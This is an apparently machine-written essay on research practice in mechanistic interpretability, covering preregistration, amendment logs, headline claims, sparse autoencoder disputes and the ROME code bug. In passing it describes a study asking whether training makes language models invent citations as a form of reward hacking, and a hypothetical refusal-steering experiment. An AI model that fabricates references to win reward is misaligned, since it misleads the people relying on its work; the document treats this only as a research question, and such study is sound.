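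Llama and Phi met all six predictions. Mistral met five and narrowly missed one, and Qwen met five and clearly missed one. Gemma met one and narrowly missed four. Its remaining prediction had no verdict because the team had withdrawn the pass threshold on the day of the freeze, before measuring anything. Of the 29 predictions with a verdict, 23 were confirmed, five were narrowly missed and one was clearly missed.

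The plan predicted that steering would barely work in Phi, even though the layers were as easy to locate as in any model. The lead peaked in the last quarter of the network in 97% of determinant errors and in all the integration errors. On held-out cases, steering flipped 5 of 122 minus-sign errors on determinants and 3 of 68 on integrals. The same method flipped 13 of 14 such errors on integrals in Llama. The confidence interval for Llama is wide, roughly 69% to 99%, but even its lower end is far above Phi's rate.

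Agarwal and colleagues already had discovery data on Phi when they made this prediction, and they froze the plan for Phi last. The result confirms that a pattern they had reason to expect holds on new cases, but it is much weaker evidence that anyone could foresee which model will resist steering.

### How far to trust the score

The individual entries are more informative than the total of 23 out of 29. The total includes the steering prediction for Llama, which the team added after the freeze and labels exploratory. Without that prediction, the total is 22 out of 28, almost the same proportion. The total excludes a separate plan for Llama on integrals, where the results met 11 of 12 criteria.

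Some of the criteria were easy to meet. The second prediction for Llama required only that the average push be above zero at two layers, and the team had chosen those layers because their push was strong in the discovery data. Other criteria were about as likely to be missed as met. The first prediction for Qwen would have failed with two fewer late cases out of 147.

The thresholds for steering also overlap. Gemma's plan counted a flip rate of 5% or more as success, while Phi's counted a rate of up to 10% as the predicted failure. A rate of 7% in both models would have confirmed both that Gemma can be steered and that Phi can't. The actual rates, 27.3% for Gemma and 4.1% for Phi, fall outside the overlap. A group that wants to contrast two models should still set one threshold for both.

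The preregistered plan lets readers check the paper against it. The main text says that the team froze Gemma's layers 58 and 60 on discovery data. The preregistration appendix says that the team froze layers 55 and 58, and that the held-out data later pointed to 58 and 60. If the appendix is right, the team chose the layers for the main text's Gemma steering results partly using some of the same cases it tested them on.

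A frozen plan also lets readers see which claims it doesn't cover. In their discussion, Agarwal and colleagues explain why models respond differently to steering. They say steering can overcome layers that always push towards minus, while layers that amplify whichever sign the model has already chosen resist it. Llama doesn't fit this explanation, because they classify its last layer as a pure amplifier, yet steering flipped 35% of its minus-sign errors on determinants and 81% on integrals. The explanation was not among the six predictions and is best read as a conjecture.

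### A predictor that failed twice

Researchers also have to specify in the plan when they will stop revising a theory that keeps failing. Zavattari and colleagues faced this problem when they tried to train their agents to ask fewer needless questions. They compared a LoRA adapter confined to the layers where steering had worked with one spread over all layers. To pass, an adapter had to reduce needless questions without suppressing the useful ones that an ambiguous request calls for. The confined adapter passed and the full one failed on Qwen2.5-3B, but the results were reversed on gemma-2-2b.

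The team thought the overlap between two directions could explain the difference. On Qwen, the direction for asking questions was nearly perpendicular to a direction for output style (cosine 0.12), but on gemma the two overlapped more (0.52). So the team wrote down the rule that a confined edit works when the cosine is low, then tested it on OLMo-3. When the rule failed, they proposed a second one based on how deep in the network steering worked best.

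| Model | Cosine | Depth | Cosine rule predicts for the confined edit | Depth rule predicts | First outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3-7B | 0.07 | 53% | Pass | (not yet proposed) | Fail |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 0.42 | 55% | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Phi-4 | 0.21 | 55% | Pass | Fail, by losing useful questions | Fail, but useful questions survived |

Phi-4 was the deciding case because the depth rule and the cosine rule gave different predictions for it. The edit kept enough useful questions to contradict the depth rule, but it reduced the cost of supervising the agent by only 28%, short of the required 50%, which contradicted the cosine rule.

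The team had agreed beforehand to keep whichever rule matched the outcome if the two rules disagreed, and to end the search if the rules agreed and were both wrong. They had not planned for the rules to disagree and both be wrong. When that happened, they followed the spirit of the agreement and did not fit a third rule.

Simple arithmetic shows why that decision was right. Suppose five models each pass or fail a test, and a coin toss determines whether each model has some property. The chance that the property matches all five results, with its presence predicting either passing or failing, is 1 in 16. A researcher who tries 11 such properties has about an even chance of finding at least one that appears to explain every result.

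The verdict on the depth rule is less certain than the verdict on the cosine rule. OLMo-3 contradicted the cosine rule in all three complete runs, but later runs on Phi-4 gave different outcomes. The second run failed, as the depth rule predicts, because it lost 11 useful questions and the limit was 10. The third passed everything, as the cosine rule predicts. With a different random seed, the deciding case would have supported a different rule. A plan that bases a verdict on one model should specify how many training runs the verdict needs.

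### Putting a probability on each prediction

A list of confirmed predictions is hard to judge without knowing how risky they were. Zhu (2026), in *Reading the Gate, Not the Interference*, attached a confidence to each of fourteen predictions before collecting the data. The study concerns merged models, made by adding the weight changes from two fine-tuned models to one base. Researchers often blame a bad merge on interference between the two changes, which Zhu measured at each layer $\ell$ as

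$$I_\ell = h_\ell^{AB} - h_\ell^{A0} - h_\ell^{0B} + h_\ell^{00}$$

Here $h^{AB}$ is the activation in the merged model, $h^{A0}$ and $h^{0B}$ are the activations with only one of the changes applied, and $h^{00}$ is the activation in the base model. If the effects of the two changes are additive, $I_\ell$ is zero.

Seven predictions held and four failed. Three were split, meaning roughly that the general claim was right but the predicted size or range was wrong. Zhu gave a 60% probability to the prediction that an instruction template around the prompt would reduce the interference arising within each layer, but the template increased it in all three training seeds. Zhu gave only a 50% probability to the prediction that removing interference would affect two pairs of tasks differently, by a ratio above 1.3, and the measured ratios ran from 14 to 337.

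Zhu gave numerical confidences for ten of the fourteen predictions. They add up to 6.0, so about six of the ten should come true if Zhu is well calibrated. Five held and one was split. Ten predictions are too few to prove good calibration, but with an average confidence of 60%, they weren't safe predictions. Zhu rated confidence in the other four only as "high", and two of those held and two were split, which is a good reason to state confidence as a number.

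The study's main conclusion also came from failed predictions. If interference caused merged models to collapse, removing it should have restored their performance. Zhu registered thresholds for recovery, and none of the experiments met them. The seven of fourteen covers only part of the project. The abstract counts 81 predictions because it includes the follow-up studies.

### Logging what changed, and what the researcher already knew

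Plans rarely survive contact with a real experiment, so readers need to know whether a change came before or after the result it affects. The amendment log in Naboulsi (2026), *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, is a good model. The study tests whether the later stages of training make language models invent references. Most of it concerns behaviour, with one experiment that trains a probe on hidden states. Its log has fourteen entries, each with a column for the evidence in hand at the time. Five of them, in shortened form:

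| No. and date (2026) | Change | What Naboulsi knew |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 25 May | Enforced a publication cut-off for legal questions | No model had answered any question |
| 10, 15 June | Added an interpretation for a negative result in one comparison | A pilot on a different model had come out negative |
| 12, 11 August | Rechecked citations that the software had accepted as real | A blind hand-check had failed; the main analysis had not run |
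| 13, 6 September | Disclosed that only 12 of 23 planned models had run; added three | The main prediction had already failed |
| 14, 1 October | Dropped a slow method of computing confidence intervals | Its cost on 12 models; the 15-model analysis had not run |

Amendment 10 shows how easily a plan can be written so that no result would count against the thesis. The experiment compared prompts that asked for citations with prompts that asked only for a long answer. The original plan covered a clearly positive difference and a negligible one, but not a negative one. Under Naboulsi's first draft of the missing rule, all three outcomes would have been read as favourable to the thesis. That draft was rejected in two rounds of review, and the final version counts a difference of −5 percentage points or lower as a loss.

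The amendment also had to specify how to calculate the difference. On the pilot data, one reasonable formula gave about −2.0 points and another about −7.0, which fall on opposite sides of the threshold. The main study gave a clearly positive difference, so the new rule was never needed.

The plan required Naboulsi to respond if checks contradicted more than 8% of the citations that the software had accepted. A hand-check found that 8 of 20 citations were fabricated, which led to Amendment 12. Correcting the labels raised the difference between the two prompts from 12.6 to 28.4 points. The paper reports both figures, so readers can see that the conclusion holds even without the correction.

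Amendment 13 deserves the most suspicion because it added data after a null result, which normally increases the risk of a false positive. With the 23 models originally planned, the chance of detecting the predicted effect would have been 97.5%, but only 12 ran, which lowered it to 73%. Naboulsi limited the added risk by choosing three more models from the original list and deciding in advance to stop collecting data when the chance of detection reached 80%, whatever the result. The chance reached 83%, and the effect still did not appear.

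The log also records how the probe experiment departed from the plan. The plan named a 70-billion-parameter model as the main target, but the available computer could load only an 8-billion-parameter one, in 4-bit precision. The paper therefore calls the registered hypothesis untested. It also reports that Naboulsi wrote the code for one control after seeing the probe's score of 0.886.

### Objections

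Much interpretability work starts without a hypothesis. A researcher exploring a model can't name the relevant layer beforehand, and a plan written too early may lock in a bad choice. Gemma's four near-misses happened at least partly because the layers fixed in advance were not the ones with the strongest effect.

This is a good argument against registering exploration, but not against registering the test that follows it. A project can freeze its plan in stages. Zhu issued the plan in numbered versions, and version 1.5, which came after the first experiment, kept the earlier verdicts and added predictions for experiments that had not yet run. Interpretability researchers can also get fresh data more easily than most scientists. The refusal group, for example, can write another 200 requests in an afternoon. To test Gemma's better layers honestly, researchers would freeze a second plan and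 use a new batch of problems.

A private git history is weak evidence to outsiders that a plan came before the results, because Git takes a commit's date from the user's own computer, and the user can set any date or rewrite the history afterwards. The history is still useful as a memory aid for the team. Zavattari and colleagues kept only private notes, so they decline to call their practice preregistration. They say that readers have "only our word that they came first".

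Naboulsi registered the plan with OSF on 27 May 2026, so an outside body has a record of the date. The public code repository has a new commit history because the original would have exposed the test questions. Naboulsi instead publishes hashes of the frozen files, which let a reviewer who asks for the originals confirm that they match, but don't by themselves show when the files were written.

Even an official registration date doesn't prove that the experiment was run afterwards. Anyone can download the weights of an open model, so a dishonest team could run the whole experiment and register it the next day. The best protection is to test on something that did not exist at the time of registration, such as a model not yet released or requests that another group writes later. Casper's predictions had this advantage, since they concerned an unpublished paper from another organisation. In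 most studies, registration can realistically only stop honest researchers from fooling themselves, but that is probably a more common problem than dishonesty.

A registered analysis can also run on broken code. The faulty stop token in Zavattari and colleagues' OLMo-3 runs would have distorted the outcome no matter when they wrote their prediction. The problem in Zhu's study was subtler. All 1,296 measurements in the main experiment passed the plan's numerical checks, but a later comparison in 32-bit precision showed that 75–90% of one key quantity, the new interference each layer creates, was rounding error from bf16 weights. One of the registered predictions about this quantity was that pairs of tasks with unusual geometry would fall in the same narrow range as the rest. It held, but the range was narrow largely because rounding affects all tasks alike.

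Zhu caught this because version 1.6 of the plan added the precision comparison and specified in advance how to interpret it. So a plan should include the blocking checks and a rule for repairs, because researchers can use a bug fix as an excuse to rerun an analysis they didn't like. Naboulsi lists five changes made to the registered scripts after the freeze and explains why each one didn't affect the estimates. If a repair does change an estimate, the paper should report both the original and the new value.

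Finally, preregistration can become a formality if a team registers predictions that can't fail, then reports that most of them came true. Several of the sign-error thresholds are nearly that easy to meet, since they require only that an average fall on the right side of zero. Counting successful predictions makes the problem worse, because a team can raise the count by splitting one easy claim into five.

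For each prediction, the plan should name a plausible result that would count against it, which Naboulsi's first draft did not do. It should also state how likely the researchers think each prediction is to succeed. If they are 95% confident in every prediction, they have tested very little, even if all of the predictions come true.

### Whether registration improves reliability

Nobody appears to have compared preregistered interpretability findings with unregistered ones to see which hold up better. The studies described here are all from 2026, and independent groups have had little time to repeat them.

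These studies do show that researchers with a frozen plan report failures. Agarwal and colleagues report six predictions that fell short, Zhu reports four outright failures, and Naboulsi's main prediction about training did not hold. Both of the rules that Zavattari and colleagues tested failed, and they cite another registered study, on specialised components in a large model, in which most of the hypotheses failed. But teams that choose to register are probably more careful already, and that may explain their candour better than registration does.

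The closest thing to a direct measurement of preregistration's effect is a comparison between choosing the layer on training episodes and choosing it on test episodes. The choice changed the result by 8 points in one model family and made no difference in the other four. This evidence comes from one team studying one behaviour with a very large effect. A proper comparison would rerun the main experiments from registered and unregistered papers on similar questions, using new prompts, and measure how much the effects shrink. The reruns would take little work for any paper that released its code and exact settings.

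## Writing headline claims and limitations that agree

Suppose the refusal group's steering test meets its preregistered criteria. The plan specified what counts as a pass but not how to describe it. The group could cite the same result to claim that adding a vector makes the model refuse more often, or that the group has found the mechanism of refusal.

A paper's headline claim is the result claimed in its title, abstract and announcement. Many people read only these, so they will miss a qualification that appears only in the body of the paper. The safest way to write an abstract is to list what each experiment can support before wording the claims.

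### Four kinds of claim

| Claim | Refusal example | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Readout: the activations contain the information | A probe at layer 14 separates harmful from harmless requests | Accuracy on new requests, compared with shuffled labels and a classifier that sees only the words |
| Control: changing the activations changes behaviour | Adding the vector raises the refusal rate | An effect on new requests that other vectors of the same length don't produce |
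| Natural use: the model relies on this mechanism when nobody intervenes | The model refuses because of this direction | An effect at the size of natural activation differences, a loss of the behaviour when the direction is removed, and later computation that treats the edited value as the theory predicts |
| Generality: the finding holds for other models and inputs | Chat models refuse by means of such a direction | The same tests on models and inputs that represent the group named in the claim |

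Each claim is stronger than the one above it, but a paper can claim generality alongside any of the others. A team could show readout in twenty models without showing control in any of them.

The evidence for control and natural use draws on *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (Shih, Winnicki and Darve, 2026), which sets out three interpretations of a successful edit and a test for each. If researchers edit the activations at the end of the network and the answer changes, they have changed the output directly. If they edit an earlier layer and behaviour changes, later computation responds to the edit. To claim that they changed a state the model computes with, they have to write in a different value, vary the operation that comes next, and check that the result follows from both.

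### Readout without control

People take more risk after a paper loss than after a realized (settled) one, a pattern economists call the realization effect. Walsh and Barkett (2026), in *Representation Without Control*, asked whether the small model Gemma 3 4B represents the difference between paper and realized outcomes, and whether that representation controls its choices.

They wrote pairs of prompts that differed only in whether the outcome was still open ("paper") or settled ("realized"). They used 756 pairs to compute a direction at layer 18, subtracting the mean activation on paper prompts from the mean on realized prompts. In 91% of 756 new pairs, the realized prompt lay further along this direction. The figure was 81% for 324 pairs that asked for a risky decision and 93% for 28 pairs written by another language model. The readout claim is well supported by these results.

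They then added the direction to Gemma's activations while it answered 648 prompts, each asking for a wager of 1 to 1,000 Swiss francs and a risk rating. At four positive strengths, the average wager rose by 7 to 15 francs. At the one negative strength, which should have had the opposite effect, it rose by 12 francs. The median change was zero at all five strengths.

A simple correlation would have misled them. Across all prompts, wagers were 84 francs higher for each standard deviation further along the direction. Once they controlled for the subject, the amount and other features of the prompt, the difference fell to 5 francs and was no longer significant.

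The null result for steering is less secure than the readout result. Walsh and Barkett argue that weak steering can't explain it, because a negative push should still have reversed the effect. But a push too weak to matter would produce noise in both directions, which is roughly what they found. On the decision prompts, realized and paper versions differed by an average of 137 along the direction, and the strongest push was 150. If the two numbers are on the same scale, the strongest push was not much larger than the average difference between the prompts.

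Walsh and Barkett's positive control doesn't settle the matter. Steering in one direction raised the share of scenarios that Gemma labelled "realized" from 14% to 20%, and steering in the other lowered it to 12%, but the test used a slightly different vector and some prompts contained the instruction twice. Walsh and Barkett disclose both problems and call the test diagnostic.

The study shows that a direction can be readable without being useful for steering at the strengths tested, but it doesn't show that Gemma doesn't use the information. In their limitations section, Walsh and Barkett restrict the null result to one model, one layer and one steering method, but a reader who sees only the title could easily assume it applies more broadly.

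### Control without natural use

Shih and colleagues first built a case in which they knew what natural use would look like. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model to follow a series of moves and write down the state after each one. The state included a hidden bit that depended on the order of the moves. They changed the model's internal value for this bit without changing the written text.

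If the model computes with the edited value, its next state should be the result of applying the coming move to that value. This happened in 80% of cases in one version of the task and 91% in the other, compared with about 2% for random edits of the same kind. When the researchers changed the coming move, the next state changed to match, which could not have happened if the edit only pushed the model towards a particular answer.

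They then tested function vectors, a common type of steering vector. A function vector is an average of the outputs of a few attention heads (the parts of a layer that move information between tokens) while the model performs a task. The prompts contained scrambled examples of the task, and the researchers measured how far each intervention restored the right answer:

$$E = \frac{\text{average gain from the intervention}}{\text{average gain from the reference}}$$

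The reference replaced the last token's activations at every remaining layer with those from a prompt containing correct examples. The gain is the change in the log-probability of the right answer relative to a wrong one.

| Intervention at one layer | Qwen2.5-7B, present to past tense | Llama-3.1-8B, English to Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| Function vector at full strength | 0.544 | 0.824 |
| Function vector at the size of the natural change | 0.007 | 0.017 |
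| The model's own activation from the correct prompt | 0.014 | −0.015 |
| Vector for a different task, same length | 0.665 | −0.028 |
| Random vector, same length | 0.175 | −0.316 |

The vectors worked only when they were far larger than anything the correct prompt produced at that layer, 77 times the typical change in Qwen and 26 times in Llama. This is good evidence that the vectors can control the models' output, but no evidence that the models normally use them. In Qwen, a vector for a different task worked slightly better than the right one, so the result doesn't support even the claim that the right vector carries the past tense.

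Shih and colleagues interpret the failures cautiously because they replaced the activation at only one token and one layer, and could have missed a task state spread over several. They also chose settings in which steering worked well, so their abstract limits the result to "two selected model–task settings".

### What "language models" means in a title

Interpretability papers usually study a few models and draw conclusions about many. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, points out that the field has not agreed on what counts as a representative sample of models, or on what makes mechanisms in two different models the same.

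He proposes five ways they could match. They could perform the same function, appear at the same point in training, occupy similar layers, connect to other parts in the same way, or correspond to similar regions of the weights. He considers only the first strictly necessary, but a paper should state which ones it claims.

Trott tested two of them on attention heads that attend mainly to the preceding token. He used four Pythia models, with 14 million to 410 million parameters, and nine training runs of each that differed only in random seed. In all four sizes, the heads emerged after roughly 1,000 training steps, but their location varied. In the smallest model, they appeared in layer 3 in some runs and in layer 4 in others.

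A claim about timing therefore held across runs, but a claim about the exact layer could fail even for a retrained copy of the same model. The refusal group should treat "layer 14" as a fact about its own checkpoint. Trott chose an easy case, since all the models were trained on the same data. He also measured only where the heads attend. He did not test whether they contribute the same thing to predictions, which is the one match he considers necessary.

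Generality across inputs needs its own evidence, since a feature found in chat data can fail on web text.

### The dispute over Anthropic's SAE features

In May 2024, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues at Anthropic published *Scaling Monosemanticity*, which applies sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to Claude 3 Sonnet, a large commercial model. The abstract opens with the claim that SAEs "can extract interpretable features". One feature responded to the Golden Gate Bridge. When the team set a "transit infrastructure" feature to five times its maximum, Claude's advice on getting to a shop down the street changed from walking to walking across a bridge.

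Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, tested Anthropic's claims that SAEs produce interpretable features and that researchers can steer a model with them. They used Llama 3.1 8B, an open model, and Llama Scope, a public collection with an SAE for each of the model's 32 layers. A language model had written a label for each feature.

Both claims held in their basic form. A coffee feature in layer 18 responded to coffee terms in English, German and Japanese, and responded more strongly to sentences more closely related to coffee. Strengthening it changed the model's answer about its favourite drink from a margarita to coffee. Features for regret and hypothetical phrasing also behaved as labelled.

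Other features did not:

| Label | What Ronge and colleagues found |
|---|---|
| References to coffee (layer 29) | Responds to "coff", including in "coffin"; suppressing it makes the model write "casket" |
| Exposure to hazards or influential experiences | Also responds to exposure in photography |
| Mentions of tennis | The favourite sport becomes soccer at strength 1 and tennis at strength 2 |
| Effects of coffee on health | The favourite drink is coffee at strength 5 but tea at 6 |
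| Pigeons and airborne topics | The example of a bird becomes an American robin at every strength tried |

They also compared five coffee features in layer 18, using a list of words chosen to suit each feature's label. The matching feature responded most strongly on two of the five lists, compared with one expected by chance.

These failures don't all count against the same claim. The "coffin" feature is consistent, because it responds to "coff" and steers toward "coff". Its label is wrong, which is a fault in the automatic labelling and perhaps not in the SAE. The tennis result is weaker evidence. Ronge and colleagues show one continuation for each steering strength, sampled with some randomness, so the switch to soccer may be due to chance.

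The claim "SAEs produce interpretable features" is true if some features are interpretable, however many are not. Many readers will take it to mean that most features are interpretable, and Ronge and colleagues quote Anthropic calling its features "generally interpretable". Only a random sample of features can test that stronger claim. Ronge and colleagues say they offer examples because they lack the resources for a representative sample, so they also have no failure rate to support their conclusion that current methods "often fall short" of the reliability that safety needs. They reasonably argue that even a few failures this easy to find are a concern for any safety-critical use.

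Several differences leave it open whether Claude's features have the same faults:

- Anthropic's largest SAE had about 34 million features, roughly 1,000 times as many as each Llama Scope SAE. A larger dictionary might separate coffee from coffins. It might also produce more near-duplicates, since one San Francisco feature in Anthropic's smallest SAE became eleven in the largest.
- Claude 3 Sonnet is a different and closed model. Ronge and colleagues assume that similar features arise in different models, which is the kind of generality that Trott says needs evidence.
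- Anthropic set a feature to a multiple of its maximum activation. Ronge and colleagues used a different scale, so a strength of 5 in one study isn't a strength of 5 in the other, and nobody can yet compare how narrow the working range is.

Both studies support a more modest headline, that SAEs find some features researchers can recognise and steer with, but researchers can't identify those features from their labels alone. To support a stronger claim, researchers would have to draw features at random from a large SAE and test each label against new text and against steering.

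### Negative headlines can overreach too

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether SAEs help detect harmful intent in prompts unlike those used for training. The SAEs did worse than linear probes, and the team announced that it was giving fundamental SAE research lower priority "for the moment".

Researchers then disagreed about what had failed, and one objection was that even a perfect SAE might not help here. A classifier restricted to a few clean concepts may generalise no better than an ordinary probe, so its failure is little evidence of whether the SAE found the right concepts. On this view, a linear probe's win counts against interpretability more widely, at least for this task, because a probe used only as a classifier explains nothing and its success means the task didn't need an explanation.

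A team member replied that the decision was based on more than one experiment. SAEs had also failed in several other practical uses and had known faults, such as missing features. The size of the gap mattered too, because an SAE that had captured the concept of harmful intent should have performed at least nearly as well as the probe.

The reply justifies the team's change of priorities better than it justifies a general headline. The experiment compares two tools on one task, so it can't show whether the SAE was poor or the task suited probes. "SAEs did worse than linear probes at detecting harmful intent in unfamiliar prompts" is accurate. Supporting "SAEs don't work" would require evidence of failures across many uses, and supporting "interpretability doesn't work" would require evidence that other methods fail as well. Poor reconstruction of activations, however, is evidence about SAEs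 in particular.

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, word a similar result well. They report that simple baselines matched SAEs on several probing tasks, then add that they "cannot discount SAEs' utility on other tasks". Their companion post, *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, calls the results "substantially more negative" than earlier ones but presents the paper as a single data point.

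### When a limitation is candid

The limitation "We studied only one model, and future work should test others" applies to a large share of papers, but it is a ritual if the abstract still makes claims about language models in general. A candid limitation names the threat to validity, gives its likely direction and size, and identifies the claim it narrows. Authors can tell the two apart by checking which sentence in the abstract they had to change because of the limitation.

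Shih and colleagues give a good example. One of their extra experiments required two vectors to have equal lengths, within a relative tolerance of 0.00001 fixed in advance. The mismatch reached 0.00012. They publish the results, which favour their argument, but don't use them to support the main conclusion.

Walsh and Barkett's account of malformed answers is nearly as good. They report that at the negative strength, 106 of 216 answers to one group of prompts broke the required format, compared with 46 of 216 in another group, and they advise relying on the well-formed answers. They also admit that they calculated no uncertainty intervals for the steering effects, so readers can't tell how large an effect the null result excludes.

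Sometimes nobody can estimate the size. The paper should then say so and drop any claim that depends on the threat being small.

### Rewriting an abstract

Here is how the refusal group might first write up its work. The abstract and all the numbers are invented.

> **Refusal Mechanisms Survive Medical Fine-Tuning.** We show that language models represent refusal as a single direction. A probe identifies it with 95% accuracy, and steering along it controls refusal. The mechanism survives medical fine-tuning, which demonstrates that safety behaviour is robust to domain adaptation.
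>
> *Limitations.* We examined a limited number of models and datasets, so our results may not generalise. Future work should explore larger models.

The group's results are as follows:

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Probe on unseen requests | 95% correct; a classifier that sees only the words gets 89% |
| Steering the medical model on 200 harmless requests | Refusals rise from 10% to 31%; the best of 19 random vectors adds 4 points |
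| Steering the base model on the same requests | Refusals rise from 10% to 34% |
| Medical model, vector scaled to the natural difference | Refusals rise by 2 points |
| Medical model, direction removed, harmful requests | Refusals fall from 92% to 86% |

1. Check what the probe read. It separated harmful from harmless requests, which isn't the same as detecting refusal, and the words alone did almost as well. The sentence about representing refusal has to go.

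2. Put the number in the control claim. "Controls refusal" becomes a rise from 10% to 31%, with the random vectors for comparison.

3. Test the word "mechanism". The vector did very little at its natural size, and the model still refused most harmful requests without the direction. The group has shown control but not natural use.

4. Test the word "survives". Steering added 24 points in the base model and 21 in the medical one. If the runs are treated as independent, the 95% interval for the difference of 3 points runs from about −8 to +14. Fine-tuning could have removed more than half of the effect. The group can say that the effect is still there, but not that it is unchanged.

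5. Name what the group tested. "Language models" becomes one model with one adapter. The phrase about robust safety behaviour has no experiment behind it.

The new version reads:

> **A Refusal Vector Still Works in One Chat Model After Medical Fine-Tuning.** In an 8-billion-parameter chat model fine-tuned on medical conversations, adding a vector at layer 14 raised refusals of harmless requests from 10% to 31%. No random vector of the same length added more than 4 points. Before fine-tuning, the rise was from 10% to 34%, and we can't rule out that fine-tuning weakened the effect by up to 14 points. The vector had little effect when scaled to the size of natural activation differences, and removing the direction left most refusals of harmful requests in place. The direction can influence refusal, but we have no good evidence that the model normally depends on it. *Limitations.* Nine of the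 200 steered replies from the medical model were unreadable, and we counted them as non-refusals. All the unsteered replies were readable. If all nine were refusals, the rise would be 25.5 points instead of 21, so counting them this way can only have understated the effect. With 200 requests, we would probably miss a weakening of less than 11 points, so we claim only that the effect is still present. We tested only single English questions in the chat format. We expect a smaller effect on other text, which we haven't tested and our claim doesn't cover.

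The revised abstract is longer and less exciting, but it adds the most interesting result, which is that the vector works even though the model mainly relies on something else.

### Does candour cost acceptances?

Authors may reasonably worry that reviewers will copy the limitations paragraph into the list of reasons to reject, since copying a weakness takes less effort than finding one. Nobody appears to have measured how often this happens in interpretability. The paper by Kantamneni and colleagues reported a negative result with an explicit bound on it, and was accepted at ICML, a leading machine learning conference. Such papers can therefore get in, but this one case is weak evidence of how likely acceptance is, because rejected papers are mostly invisible.

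Narrowing the claim removes some of the risk. A reviewer can hardly complain that one model doesn't represent all models if the title mentions only one. Giving a number also helps, because without a statement like "at most 4.5 points, in the direction that weakens our result", a reviewer might assume the worst. Some downside probably remains, because a narrow title attracts fewer readers.

A team can publish early, small or negative results outside the review system and label them as preliminary. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) asks readers to treat its contents like a colleague's remarks at a lab meeting, not like a mature paper. Google DeepMind followed this model with a progress update on work that had not met its bar for a paper, including replications and negative results.

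Calling a result "preliminary" lowers the reader's confidence but doesn't specify what the claim covers. In one of Anthropic's updates, Jack Lindsey set individual SAE features in a four-layer transformer to zero or doubled them, and reports that this affected the model more than expected by chance. He calls the results preliminary, then concludes that SAE features are "high-leverage" ways to influence model outputs. Someone who quotes that conclusion may well leave out both the label and the model's size, so the size belongs in the same sentence as the conclusion.

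## Releasing code and having the results checked

An abstract can match its evidence and still rest on a wrong line of code, which other people can find only if they have the code. A well-documented example is ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), a 2022 method for changing a single fact in a language model. The code did not correctly implement the published equation, which was right.

### How public code exposed the fault in ROME

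ROME edits one weight matrix $W$, which it treats as a lookup table. A key vector $k$ that represents the subject of the fact goes in, and a value vector comes out. To insert a new fact, ROME computes a new value $v$ and adds this update to $W$:

$$\Delta = (v - Wk)\,\frac{k^{T}C^{-1}}{k^{T}C^{-1}k}$$

$C$ is a fixed matrix computed from many other keys. The key $k$ is averaged over several copies of the prompt, each preceded by different random text, so that the edit works in different contexts. Multiplying out gives $(W+\Delta)k = v$, as intended.

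Users noticed that some single edits wrecked the whole model, which might then repeat one word endlessly. Gupta, Baskaran and Anumanchipalli (2024), in *Rebuilding ROME*, looked for the cause in the mathematics and found none. They then read the code, which computed

$$\Delta_{\text{code}} = (v - Wk_o)\,\frac{k^{T}C^{-1}}{k^{T}C^{-1}k_o}$$

where $k_o$ is the key from the plain prompt, without the random text.

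The mismatch matters most in the denominator. With the same key on both sides, $k^{T}C^{-1}k$ is a kind of squared length, so it is always positive and is small only if the key is small. With two different keys, it can be close to zero even if both are long. For example, if $C$ is the identity matrix and $k = (3, 1)$, the correct denominator is 10. If $k_o = (-0.9, 3)$, which is almost as long as $k$, the denominator is 0.3, which makes the update about 33 times larger.

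A second group, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2024), independently found the same mismatch. Their paper, *The Fall of ROME*, compared edits that wrecked GPT-2 XL with ordinary edits. The denominator averaged 0.04 for the destructive edits and 9.60 for the ordinary ones, while the numerators differed only by a factor of about two.

They also explained why so few edits are affected. In GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, another open model, nearly all the destructive edits concerned a one-word subject at the start of the prompt. The first token can't use information from any other token, so its activation is unusual. When random text is added in front, the subject is no longer first, so $k$ becomes ordinary while $k_o$ stays unusual. Llama 2 puts a special start token before every prompt, which avoids this problem, but it also collapsed when the researchers left that token out.

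The usual tests were poorly suited to finding the bug. Multiplying out the faulty version gives $(W+\Delta_{\text{code}})k_o = v$, so the edit always took hold on the plain prompt, which is the prompt the tests used. Gupta and colleagues measured the effect of using $k$ throughout:

| 5,000 edits | Original code | Corrected code |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, single edits: new fact preferred | 99.92 | 99.74 |
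| GPT-J, single edits: also on paraphrases | 96.29 | 99.09 |
| GPT-J, single edits: other facts unharmed | 75.80 | 80.62 |
| GPT-J, single edits: overall score | 89.32 | 92.22 |
| GPT-J, edits applied one after another: overall score | 57.53 | 80.20 |
| GPT-2 XL, single edits: overall score | 89.35 | 89.18 |

The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three measures above it. On single edits, the corrected code raised it by only about 3 points for GPT-J and slightly lowered it for GPT-2 XL. Destructive edits are too rare to move an average much. They matter when someone applies thousands of edits to one model, because a single bad edit spoils every edit after it.

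The averages also hide a drawback of the correction. Yang and colleagues found that consistent keys stopped the collapse, but most of the edits that used to cause it then failed. They succeeded in 5% of those cases on GPT-2 XL and 31% on GPT-J, because the edit was now tied to the averaged key while the test used the plain prompt. Putting random text in front of the test prompt raised both figures to 100% but didn't help Llama 2. Gupta and colleagues add that models still degrade gradually under thousands of corrected edits.

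Two groups could find this fault because the code was public. Finding it still took about two years, even though ROME was popular and researchers were using it in interpretability and unlearning work. During that time, people could reasonably have blamed the collapses on the method itself or on the facts being edited.

### What a release needs

Code alone was enough to find ROME's fault, but finding many of the errors described earlier would take more than code. The machine learning conference NeurIPS (2020) encouraged authors to release a list of software dependencies, the training and evaluation code, the main result with instructions for reproducing it, and the trained model. An interpretability release should also include the individual measurements and the runs that didn't work.

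| Item | What a stranger can't do without it |
|---|---|
| Code at a fixed commit (the permanent identifier of one version), with the command for each result | Know whether the public code is the code that produced the numbers |
| Exact versions of all libraries, ideally as a container that installs them | Rule out a changed default as the reason for a different result |
| Hash of the base model, and the adapter file with its own hash | Confirm that they are studying the same model |
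| Raw records: for each prompt, the token numbers, the full reply, the score and the settings | Rescore the replies or spot a parsing fault |
| Random seeds for training, data splits and control vectors | Tell a bug from ordinary variation |
| A log of failed and abandoned runs | Count how many tests the group tried before one passed |

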